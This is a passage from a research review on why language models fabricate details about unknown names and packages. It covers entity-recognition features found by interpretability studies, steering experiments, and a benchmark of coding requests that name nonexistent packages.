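Ferrando and colleagues used two versions of Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gemma Scope, a public collection, already contained sparse autoencoders for every layer of both models, so they could search these autoencoders for features that respond to known or unknown entities.

They first tested what each model knew by asking it to fill in facts, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director, about 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess a fact correctly or know an entity but not the facts in the test.

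For each feature, they then counted how often it was active at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with it active

For example, a feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. A feature could score well on players by responding only to basketball stars, so they judged each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

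The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers chose one feature that responds mainly to known entities and one that responds mainly to unknown ones. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both on 800 entities that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside, and found AUROCs of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one known and one unknown entity, the unknown-entity feature ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

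Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This test included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on which they repeated much of the study.

| Share of new songs with the feature active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features mostly respond as they should. But in the larger Gemma model, the known-entity feature was active on more than a fifth of songs the model had presumably never encountered, which looks like false recognition without any steering.

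### Turning recognition up and down

The main steering experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained to decline some questions it lacks the information to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and added a feature's direction to the model's internal state at the end of the name and the end of the question. The unknown-entity direction made the model abstain almost every time. The known-entity direction made it abstain slightly less often than it did without steering, and adding this direction was enough to produce the invented details about Wilson Brown.

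They also edited the model so that it could no longer produce the unknown-entity signal. From each weight matrix that adds to the internal state, they subtracted the part pointing in the unknown-entity direction. The edited model abstained far less often. This is better evidence for the familiarity view than the effect of adding the signal, because it suggests that the original model's abstentions depended on this direction.

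The answers also change with the strength of the push. Without any push, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player outside its knowledge. A moderate push in the unknown-entity direction produced a reply that it had no access to such information, and a stronger one produced a reply that it couldn't find a player of that name. Still higher strengths produced a request for the correct spelling, and then an answer that substituted a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart", even though the signal is supposed to prevent fabrication.

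The effects were weaker in the other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity direction increased abstentions, but the known-entity direction did not reduce them. This is a problem for the familiarity view, which says that false recognition turns off refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the Gemma models whether they were sure they knew an entity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even when the entity was unknown. Adding the unknown-entity direction to questions about known entities made "yes" less likely, and adding the known-entity direction to questions about unknown entities made it slightly more likely. These directions therefore affect what the model reports about its own knowledge as well as whether it answers.

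A base model, the version before chat training, only continues text. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in base Gemma 2, using autoencoders trained on that version, yet the same directions changed how often the chat version abstained. They conclude that chat training made use of a recognition mechanism that was already there. This makes sense, since distinguishing people who appear in the training data from people who don't also helps a model predict text.

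### How recognition affects the search for facts

Language models move information between tokens with components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the highest weights. To find the heads that matter for facts, Ferrando and colleagues ran the model on a prompt about a known entity and a prompt about an unknown one. They then copied internal states from the first run into the second, one at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the prediction towards the first run's answer.

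Once the early layers have combined the parts of a name at its last token, later heads read facts from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in Gemma 2 2B carried words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another carried "NBA" and "basketball".

These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity direction lowered their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity direction raised it for unknown names. To check that this was more than a side effect of disturbing the model, the researchers compared each direction's effect with the effects of ten random features' directions. The known-entity direction raised attention significantly more than all ten random directions in both Gemma models and more than seven of them in Llama.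 The unknown-entity direction lowered attention significantly more than all ten in Llama and nine in Gemma 2 2B, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B.

Recognition thus seems to make the model more likely to answer and to make certain heads try to retrieve facts from the name. The model has no stored facts about a made-up name, so it presumably falls back on whatever is typical for that kind of entity. This would explain why fabricated details so often sound reasonable.

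### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual responses. The researchers built a more interpretable approximation of the model out of features, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next token. This produces a map of how the model arrived at one word. Anthropic notes that the map captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for a short prompt.

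Their unknown person was Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. That is reasonable for a text predictor, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked the same thing as a user would ask the chat assistant, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name. The map of the apology's first word has the following parts:

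1. Features related to sport push the model towards naming one.
2. "Can't answer" features push it towards an apology. Their input comes from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so they are on by default.
3. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features. They take their input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a feature that responds to first names in general, so they also seem to come on whenever a name appears.

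Nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model apologised. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model stopped abstaining and named a sport, quite consistently chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". Chess has no connection with Jordan or with anyone called Batkin, so the known-answer features apparently allow the model to answer without supplying the content of the answer.

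Some results didn't fit this explanation. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model abstain about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their natural levels to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar researcher and an unfamiliar paper

The model also fabricated an answer without any intervention. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

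The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually abstained. A fairly weak recognition signal had been enough to turn off the refusal, and the model then made a plausible guess.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the familiarity view, because the false signal arose naturally and removing it restored the refusal. Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't fit the Karpathy case very well, since the model evidently connected his name with deep learning and lacked only the particular fact in the question. A signal can correctly mark a person as familiar without reliably indicating whether the model can name one of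 their papers. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know? (2026)* similarly separates familiarity from factual reliability in Bielik, a Polish language model.

The Karpathy case therefore involves the exact name of a real person. It shows that a model may fabricate when recognition is stronger than knowledge, but this didn't require the name to resemble another one.

### Michael Jordan's features on Michael Batkin

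In a small independent replication, an experimenter tried a similar intervention on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The experimenter used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what a layer computes instead of the state it produces. The experimenter found 4,697 features that were active in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not in the same sentence about Michael Batkin, and added them to the Batkin sentence at different strengths.

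| Strength of the added features | Probability of "basketball" | Most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | golf |
| 1× | 8.7% | golf |
| 2× | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5× | 1.6% | course |
| 10× | 0.6% | course |

At twice their normal strength, the features made basketball the most likely sport for a person who doesn't exist. At higher strengths, the prediction stopped making sense. Basketball's probability never came close to the 72.8% the model gave it for Jordan.

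This supports the familiarity view less strongly than the Claude result does. Many of the 4,697 features presumably represent Jordan's sport, so adding them may transfer a fact from Jordan to Batkin, which would be closer to substitution than to the chess answer. The model was also a base model, with no default refusal for the features to turn off.

A control experiment raises further doubts. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan sentence cut the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features cut it by 29. The experimenter also found 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the made-up names, and removing them made little difference. So the replication didn't find a small set of general recognition features like those in the other two studies, perhaps because it used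 a different kind of dictionary.

### Do these signals matter in ordinary questions?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model with additions about twice as large as its whole internal state. Additions that large could work by disrupting the model in ways that never occur naturally, so Che and Li tested the same features at more realistic levels.

Repeating the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities raised abstentions from 33% to 79%, which confirms the published effect. A second test used 400 new questions and set the unknown-entity feature to 15.5, a high but naturally occurring value, at the last token of the name. Abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The original steering had pushed the feature to about 118, nearly four times the highest value in the unmodified questions. Setting it to that level at only the last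 token of the name raised abstentions by 12 percentage points.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing the familiarity view, Che and Li paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstained on 41 more questions about unknown entities than about known ones. They then copied the known-entity feature's value from each known entity to its unknown partner, so that the two should be equally familiar by this measure. If the feature controlled abstention, the gap should have disappeared. It shrank by eight, or 20%, which could be due to chance.

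Che and Li found a larger effect when they used the average difference between the internal states for known and unknown entities, which captures more than one feature. In Gemma, giving unknown entities the value of known ones along this direction removed 61% of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B it removed only 7%, but giving known entities the value of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the gap. It is therefore much easier to make Llama abstain about a familiar entity than answer about an unfamiliar one, which agrees with the earlier failure to reduce its abstentions by steering. Che and Li caution that later parts of a model may compensate for a change at a single token, so the 7% could understate how much Llama uses the signal.

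A model may also detect that an entity is unfamiliar and fabricate anyway. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about nonexistent things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of a set of 100 questions about nonexistent things.

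If false recognition caused most of these fabrications, the internal states for many fake entities should look like those for real ones, and the probe should have confused the two. The probe may have picked up on odd-looking names like Norlandia, and the part of the model that controls abstention may use some other signal. But if the model's internal states distinguish unfamiliar names and it still doesn't abstain, the fault is in the connection between recognition and refusal, and making the name look less like a real one might not fix that.

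Galeone and colleagues found this connection weak. The direction that separated fake entities from real ones was almost at right angles to the one that made the model refuse. They also found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active on 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but strengthening it by up to 50 times didn't make the model abstain more. That seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' steering results, possibly because this feature was in layer 22 of 26, which may be too late to affect the decision.

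Some models don't seem to have a default refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The model answered 402 wrongly and abstained on 147. All 147 were about things after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions mention a year, which probably prompted the model to abstain. It got two-thirds of the obscure questions about earlier things wrong and never abstained on them.

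Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks fabricated answers and found none. This model appears to answer by default and to abstain only when it gets a special cue. A familiar-looking name therefore has no refusal to turn off, so the familiarity view can't explain the model's fabrications. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B in the same test abstained on 97.5% of the questions about recent things that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei attributes such differences to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

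*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You (2026)* tests a larger panel of models and compares groups of names by how many models recognise them. As the familiarity view predicts, models mostly abstained on the least recognised groups and almost never on the most recognised ones. But the results again differ by model, as some never abstained on any name and always wrote a confident-looking biography.

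### From false recognition to look-alike names

Raising a recognition signal can make some models fabricate. For resemblance to cause fabrication this way, the signal must also rise by mistake without intervention, and more often for names similar to known ones.

The new songs are some evidence that recognition can be mistaken, since the known-entity feature was active on 6% to 22% of them. But Ferrando and colleagues didn't report whether those titles resembled older ones, or whether the models then fabricated details about the songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data. Songs also often share titles, so the models may have correctly recognised a different song.

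Their examples of altered names count against this view. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which all resemble famous names in spelling or meaning. If resemblance easily caused false recognition, these names should have been among the most likely to trigger it. However, they are only illustrations and can't show how often the model mistakes altered names for real ones. The original names are also extremely famous, and people find it easier to reject a made-up word when it resembles a very common one. Altered versions of less famous names might be harder to detect.

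Michael Batkin is a less direct test. He shares a first name with Michael Jordan, and the model still abstained. In the circuit, the first name contributed to the refusal, because the general first-name feature strengthened the features for unfamiliar names. But Michael is so common that it hardly suggests Jordan, and the surnames have little in common. The example is evidence against the idea that one familiar part of a name is enough to turn off refusal, but it doesn't rule out an effect of closer resemblance.

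The circuit suggests what might happen with a closer name such as Michael Jorden. The general known-entity features received their input from features specific to Jordan, so the misspelled name would probably have to activate some of those specific features. They would in turn activate facts about Jordan, and the model would probably answer "basketball". That answer would be a corrected typo if the user meant Jordan and a substitution if the user meant someone else. False recognition based on one similar name should therefore tend to produce facts about that person, whereas the researchers got chess by activating general features that aren't tied to any particular person. The content of a fabricated answer could help show which of these had occurred.

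A name that resembles many others might instead weakly activate features for dozens of people, none strongly enough to supply an answer, but together enough to activate the general known-entity features. The multiple read-out model of human word recognition describes a similar effect, in which VILL can pass for a word because it partly matches so many real ones. The Karpathy case makes the idea somewhat more plausible, since weak activation was enough to turn off refusal there. But neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Anthropic's researchers counted how many similar names their unknown names had, so they didn't test this idea. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models (2026)* reports signals that vary by degree, but it matched made-up names to real ones only on token count, so differences in how natural the names looked could have contributed.

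The recognition features could also be responding to how predictable a name is. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the probability the model gave each token in a large sample of web text. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.07 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature. They concluded that predictability alone can't explain the features.

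The correlation of 0.07 doesn't rule out a substantial link between the known-entity feature and predictability, because the feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens. A feature that is nearly always off can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If the feature is treated as either on or off, a correlation of 0.07 means that the tokens that activate it are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since the last token of a famous name is easy to predict. But the test doesn't show whether, among made-up names, the more predictable ones are more likely to activate the feature. If they are, an ordinary name such as Wilson Brown could activate it without being close to the name of anyone the model has learned about.

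## Second view: a name only has to look ordinary

In the ordinary-name view, a model answers by default unless something in the request looks wrong, which is the opposite of the default that the familiarity view assumes. A name that follows the conventions for its kind therefore doesn't cause the model to decline.

Answering by default is often sensible. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) reports that npm had 5.1 million packages in January 2025 and that PyPI, the registry for Python, had 619,000. No model can know more than a fraction of these well. When a user asks for help with a package the model doesn't recognize, the package usually exists, so refusing would be wrong. The form of the name rarely shows whether the package exists, because registries have almost no naming rules beyond limiting which characters are allowed and banning duplicates.

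Models also have little chance to learn from text that something doesn't exist. Many textbooks explain why no program can solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), but nobody documents packages that don't exist. Jung and Gonen found that models behave similarly on invented terms and on rare real ones, as one would expect if models treat an invented name like a real one they have little information about.

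### The benchmark of impossible requests

The main evidence for this view comes from Dasu and colleagues, who wrote 270 programming requests, each with a built-in flaw. In 118, the task is theoretically impossible, such as exactly counting the distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. Another large group names a package, compiler flag, protocol or other thing that could exist but doesn't. The rest include misspelled package names, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, and classic problems with one condition changed so that the textbook answer is wrong.

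They also wrote 91 solvable controls, each by changing a flawed request as little as possible, for example by replacing an invented crate (a Rust package) with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused everything would do badly on these controls.

Each of the 17 models answered all 361 prompts once, giving 6,137 responses. The models range from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and all are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified each response as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer, using a note that explained the flaw in the request.

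To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand. The judge agreed with 94% of the labels (kappa 0.91). It flagged 93% of the responses that the researcher labelled as hallucinations, and the researcher agreed with 89% of its flags. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researcher first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts but then went back over every disagreement.

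The models hallucinated on 54% of the flawed requests, refused 31%, and gave a sound answer without refusing on 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. On the solvable controls, the models wrongly refused only one time in 1,547. We would expect this if the models answer by default, but they may also have recognised the real packages in the controls.

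### What the models refused

The models did much better on requests with a visible flaw. They hallucinated on 14% of prompts with a misspelled real package name and on 5% of the altered classic problems. The combined rate for three kinds of theoretical impossibility (complexity claims, the limits of machine learning and security myths) was 42%, compared with 94% for nonexistent npm packages. The models were therefore better at noticing that a request contradicted a theorem than that it named a package nobody had published.

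Rates for made-up software varied widely by ecosystem:

| Nonexistent thing | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Crates (Rust) | 87% | 84% |
| Header files (C) | 76% | 68% |
| Modules (Go) | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI modules (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

Neither view explains this order well. npm has by far the most packages, so an invented npm name probably has more real look-alikes, which fits the familiarity view. But the main Java registry, Maven, is nearly as large as PyPI (503,000 packages, by Jiang and colleagues' count), yet the Java rate is about half the Python rate. Java and Go names both include the publisher or a web address, which gives a model more chances to detect something odd, but the Go rate is nearly twice the Java rate. The order may partly reflect which names the researchers happened to choose.

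Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities but improved less on made-up names that looked plausible:

| Model size (parameters) | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm packages and crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

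The correlation between model size and hallucination rate was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for plausible nonexistent things, and the second could be due to chance (p = 0.059). With only 17 models, the two correlations aren't clearly different. The researchers ran the models with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form, which may have made them perform worse.

A comparison within one model family avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in two sizes, about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and share a training recipe. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no less on plausible nonexistent things (80% against 79%). This fits the argument that a larger model learns more of the facts in its training text, since that text includes well-known theorems but doesn't list the packages that don't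 exist.

MiniMax-M3 is an exception. It hallucinated on 31% of the plausible nonexistent things and on half of the npm packages and crates. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and on 28 of the 361 prompts it used its whole text allowance without answering. The names were equally ordinary for every model, so an ordinary appearance doesn't make fabrication inevitable.

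### Confident answers and routine requests

Of all hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications, with complete code and no warning. In another 19%, the code came with a warning that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible. In 13%, the code solved a different task without any note of the change. These shares are approximate, because the judge and the human agreed on the type in only 67% of the cases they both counted as hallucinations.

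The ordinary-name view predicts the confident fabrications. It fits the answers with warnings less well, since a model that has detected a problem should decline to answer. Answers with warnings accounted for 29% of hallucinations in the three best models, compared with 4% in the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect a problem and only later to act on it.

The wording around the task also mattered. Dasu and colleagues put each request in one of ten templates. The hallucination rate was 64% for requests to write a short example "for our internal docs", but 44% for those that began "Quick question, how do I" and 43% for those that began "I'm learning". The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Requests that mentioned a deadline (52%) or said a tech lead had asked (56%) fell in between, so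 social pressure doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers think the difference is whether the task sounds already approved or still open to question.

Each prompt appeared in only one template, so the templates also differed in their requests. The order stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request. But with only 21 to 32 prompts per template, some of the gap may still come from the prompts. If the effect is real, it extends the ordinary-name view to the whole request. It would also support the question-and-training view, because the wording changed the result without changing how closely a name resembled a real one.

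### The dotenv-vault-lite response

The request for dotenv-vault-lite shows where invented details can come from. The user wanted to load environment variables, which are settings such as passwords that programmers keep in a file named .env instead of in the code. After the install command, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a line of code that loads the package and calls its config function, with a comment saying to do this at the start of the program. A longer example set three options: path (the file to read), encoding (utf8) and debug. The response also included a version for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and a warning never to commit .env files to version control, where others could read them.

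Nearly all of this is accurate documentation for a different package, dotenv. Dotenv's manual describes a config function and recommends calling it as early as possible. It lists options named path, encoding and debug, gives utf8 as the default encoding, and strongly advises against committing the .env file. In the longer example, DeepSeek-V3.2 loaded the made-up package into a variable called dotenv.

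The made-up name is closer in spelling to another real package, dotenv-vault, which Dotenv describes as a command-line tool for syncing .env files between machines and team members. Adding "-lite" to dotenv-vault takes five edits, a normalised distance of 0.29, compared with 0.65 from dotenv. Yet the response describes a package that a program loads, like dotenv, rather than a tool that someone runs with commands such as "push" and "pull". This may be because the stated task was to load settings from a file, which is what dotenv does.

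Resemblance to a known name therefore seems to have shaped what the model invented, but that doesn't show that resemblance made it answer. A model that started to comply because nothing looked wrong would probably still take its details from the most similar real package. To find out whether resemblance affects the decision to answer, researchers would have to compare this name with an equally ordinary one that doesn't resemble a real package.

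### Why misspellings count against "closer is worse"

The models did far better on misspelled names than on invented npm packages. If they fabricated more the closer a name was to a known one, misspellings should have been the hardest cases. One of the benchmark's prompts misspells requests, a popular Python package for fetching web pages, and such a misspelling is typically only an edit or two from the real name. The invented npm package express-fastrouter is 11 edits from express, the real package it extends.

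Part of this gap comes from the scoring. If a model silently switches to the nearest real package, the answer counts as correct for a misspelled name but as a hallucination for an invented one such as serde_ultra. The scoring can't explain most of the gap, because the models mostly used the made-up names instead of replacing them with real ones. In 77% of the hallucinations about plausible nonexistent things, the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

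The misspelling result is a problem for a simple version of the resemblance hypothesis but much less of one for the familiarity view. A model that corrects a misspelling has presumably recognised the real name behind it, which the familiarity view allows for. The result also matches the prediction from human word recognition that fabrication should rise with resemblance and then fall for names so close to real ones that they are obviously errors. But comparing misspelled names with invented ones can't establish that fabrication rises and then falls in this way.

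The result also supports the ordinary-name view less than it first appears to. Spotting a misspelling often requires knowing the correct form, as with the language learners and "lamon". A model has to know numpy, Python's main package for numerical work, to see anything wrong with "numpi". In such cases, the made-up name looks suspicious because it is close to a particular name the model knows.

### Names made from familiar parts

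The benchmark's most serious weakness as a test of the two views is how the researchers built the names. Many of the made-up names contain a whole real one. Besides serde_ultra and express-fastrouter, they include regex_jit, which extends the real crate regex, and the header openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h, which extends the real openssl/rsa.h. The added words also follow programmers' habits, since programmers often advertise their packages as fast or light.

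These names look ordinary largely because their parts are familiar. Both views therefore predict that models will fabricate about them, so a high hallucination rate can't show which view is right. On the ordinary-name view, a model fails to flag regex_jit as fake because it looks like a typical crate name, whereas on the familiarity view, "regex" activates what the model knows about the real crate, which may be enough to prevent a refusal.

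Some other examples depend less on resemblance to a single known name. When asked about an npm package called @secure-io/sanitize, MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate, described it as a lightweight library from Microsoft. All 17 models hallucinated when asked to implement the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", a made-up method for indexing text. gpt-oss 120B described it in the style of a research paper and credited a mixture of real and invented authors. The name follows a standard pattern for algorithms, two surnames joined by a hyphen, but it isn't close to the name of any famous algorithm.

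These are the best examples for the ordinary-name view, but they aren't conclusive. "Sanitize", "succinct" and "suffix" are established technical terms, so the names still have familiar parts. The request for the suffix DAG also asked for an impossibly small amount of memory, so the models missed two problems. And Dasu and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate striking failures.

The most striking rates also come from very few names, with 12 prompts for npm packages and 10 for crates. One npm name that fooled no models would have lowered that category's rate by about eight percentage points. Testing 17 models on each prompt doesn't solve this, because the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Ten of the 12 npm prompts fooled at least 16 models. Across the whole benchmark, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in results and the choice of model only 15%. Dasu and colleagues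 draw conclusions only about the three broad families of requests, each with at least 100 responses per model, so the contrast between 94% and 14% is more tentative than it looks.

### Evidence from other made-up names

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, come closer to varying a name's appearance while holding its closeness to the real name steady. They asked AI coding agents to set up small software projects whose files contained one wrong package name, and counted how often the agents caught it, meaning they avoided or flagged the name before installing anything. Across nine combinations of a model and the software that runs it, agents caught names that looked like obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs and names that looked like ordinary alternative spellings, mostly with a hyphen or dot missing, in 217 of 270.

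Both groups were very close to real names, so the difference supports the idea that appearance matters in itself. One product accounted for 28 of the 53 failures on the ordinary-looking names. Without it, the agents still failed in 25 of 240 runs, against one of 240 for the misspellings. But a name that has lost only a hyphen keeps every letter of the original in order, so a model may also recognise it more strongly than a misspelling. A few ordinary-looking names also had other changes. And the agents only had to accept a name and install it, which doesn't require inventing details.

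*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a result that counts against the ordinary-name view. Llama 3.1 8B was given ten requests for made-up Python packages, many with names that looked like extensions of real ones. The model used only one name as given. In six cases it used real packages instead, such as torchvision for "torchvisionx", and in the other three it shortened the name, for example from "fastvectorai" to "fastvector". If looking ordinary were enough, the model should have accepted most of these names.

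Raj and Sahu count the six switches to real packages as refusals, but Dasu and colleagues would count a silent switch as a hallucination, so the two studies differ less than their reported rates suggest. A test of ten names on one small model is also too small to outweigh the larger benchmark. Still, dropping the extra "x" from "torchvisionx" looks more like a reaction to the known name inside it than simple acceptance of a well-formed name.

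Made-up scientific names have been tested on more models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports how 57 models responded to 200 invented species names in the standard two-part format. The prompt allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models answered "NA" in 66% of cases and gave false information in 33.6%. The rate of false information ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown.

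An ordinary-looking name is therefore not enough to make every model fabricate. The explicit "NA" option probably helped a lot, and a request for code that uses a package offers no such option. But the best models must have used something other than the format of a name to tell that it was unknown. Dasu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to closed models such as GPT-5, which they did not test.

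### Names that would tell the accounts apart

To separate the two views, the benchmark would have needed some names that look ordinary but aren't close to known ones, and some that are close to known ones but don't look ordinary. The table gives an example of each combination for a request to use a Rust crate. "Copperlane" stands for any name that suits a software package but doesn't extend or imitate a real name.

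| Made-up name | Close to a known crate | Looks ordinary | Ordinary-name view predicts | Familiarity view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serde_ultra | yes | yes | fabrication | fabrication |
| copperlane | no | yes | fabrication | abstention |
| serdde | yes | no | abstention or correction | an answer about serde |
| qxvrtl | no | no | abstention | abstention |

The views make clearly opposite predictions only in the second row. If models fabricated about names like copperlane as often as about names like serde_ultra, a name would not need to resemble a known one to prompt fabrication. If they usually abstained on copperlane, the high fabrication rates in the benchmark would probably come from the familiar parts of its names.

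Such names are harder to find than they appear from the table, because a name can be far from every real name in edit distance and still resemble one. Jiang and colleagues list other ways attackers imitate real packages, including reordering the parts of a name ("nmap-python" for python-nmap) and substituting a name with a similar meaning ("bzip" for bz2file). A fair example would have to be distant from real names in all these ways. It could also partly resemble many packages without being close to any one of them, so researchers would need to count these partial resemblances too.

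A second comparison could keep the form of the name constant and vary how well known the real part is. Researchers could add "_ultra" to serde and to a rarely used crate with a similarly short, pronounceable name. Both would look like ordinary extensions, so the ordinary-name view predicts similar rates of fabrication. The familiarity view predicts more fabrication about serde_ultra, unless the model has learned enough about serde to identify the extension as false.

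A third test could hold closeness constant and vary appearance. The names "colourama" and "colorrama" are each one letter away from colorama, a real Python package, but the first looks like a British spelling and the second like a typing error. Jiang and colleagues list "colourama" as a name attackers have used to imitate colorama, so an actual test would need similar pairs in which both names are unregistered. If models corrected the apparent typing errors but invented details about the alternative spellings, appearance would matter even when names are equally close to a known one.

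## Third view: the question and the training matter more than the name

On this view, the main causes of fabrication are the question and the model's training rather than the name. One cause may be how easily a question can be given a plausible answer. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that keep the kind of name the same and vary the question.

### One kind of company name, two questions

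Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, built SyntHal, a dataset of made-up subjects. In the first version, from January 2026, they generated 1,000 names for each of six questions by combining parts from fixed lists, such as a first name and a surname for people. They asked four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer each question in a single short phrase. A judge model counted any specific answer as a hallucination, even if it was hedged. Its labels matched the human labels on all 200 responses the researchers checked.

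| Question about a made-up subject | Gemma | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which instrument did X play? | 100% | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| Which sport did X play? | 99% | 55% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Where is X headquartered? | 92% | 46% | 98% | 98% |
| What is X's official language? | 33% | 12% | 37% | 51% |
| What is X's father's first name? | 0% | 12% | 6% | 44% |
| Who is the CEO of X? | 1% | 3% | 7% | 28% |

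The two company questions make the cleanest comparison, because both sets of company names were built from the same lists of parts. Asking for the headquarters instead of the chief executive raised the hallucination rate by 43 to 91 percentage points, depending on the model. The two sets of names were equally familiar and ordinary on average, so neither of the other views predicts this difference.

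The people also had ordinary names in every question, yet Gemma never invented a father's name and always invented an instrument. Developers may have trained these models to be careful with private people's families, but that wouldn't explain the results for companies. All six questions assume the subject exists, so the differences don't come from some questions presupposing more than others.

The name can still help a model find an answer. Qwen placed the made-up BlueRidge Group in Roanoke, Virginia, a city beside the Blue Ridge Mountains. A company's name often contains a hint of where it is based but rarely of who runs it.

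The question about official languages fits this view less well, because it has few likely answers but the models often abstained. The names may be the reason. There are only about 200 countries, so a model that has learned them all could detect that an invented one isn't among them, whereas no model has learned every company or musician.

### Relations a model can calculate

Lu and colleagues explain the differences by how models store facts. A relation is a kind of fact that links a subject to an object, as "is in the country" links the Eiffel Tower to France. For some relations, a single calculation takes the model's internal state for any subject close to its state for the right object:

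ô = Ws + b

Here s is the state for the subject, taken from a middle layer, and ô is the predicted state for the object in a late layer. W is a table of weights that mixes the numbers in s, and b is a list of numbers added at the end. This calculation is called an affine map. Each relation has one W and one b, which have to work for all its subjects.

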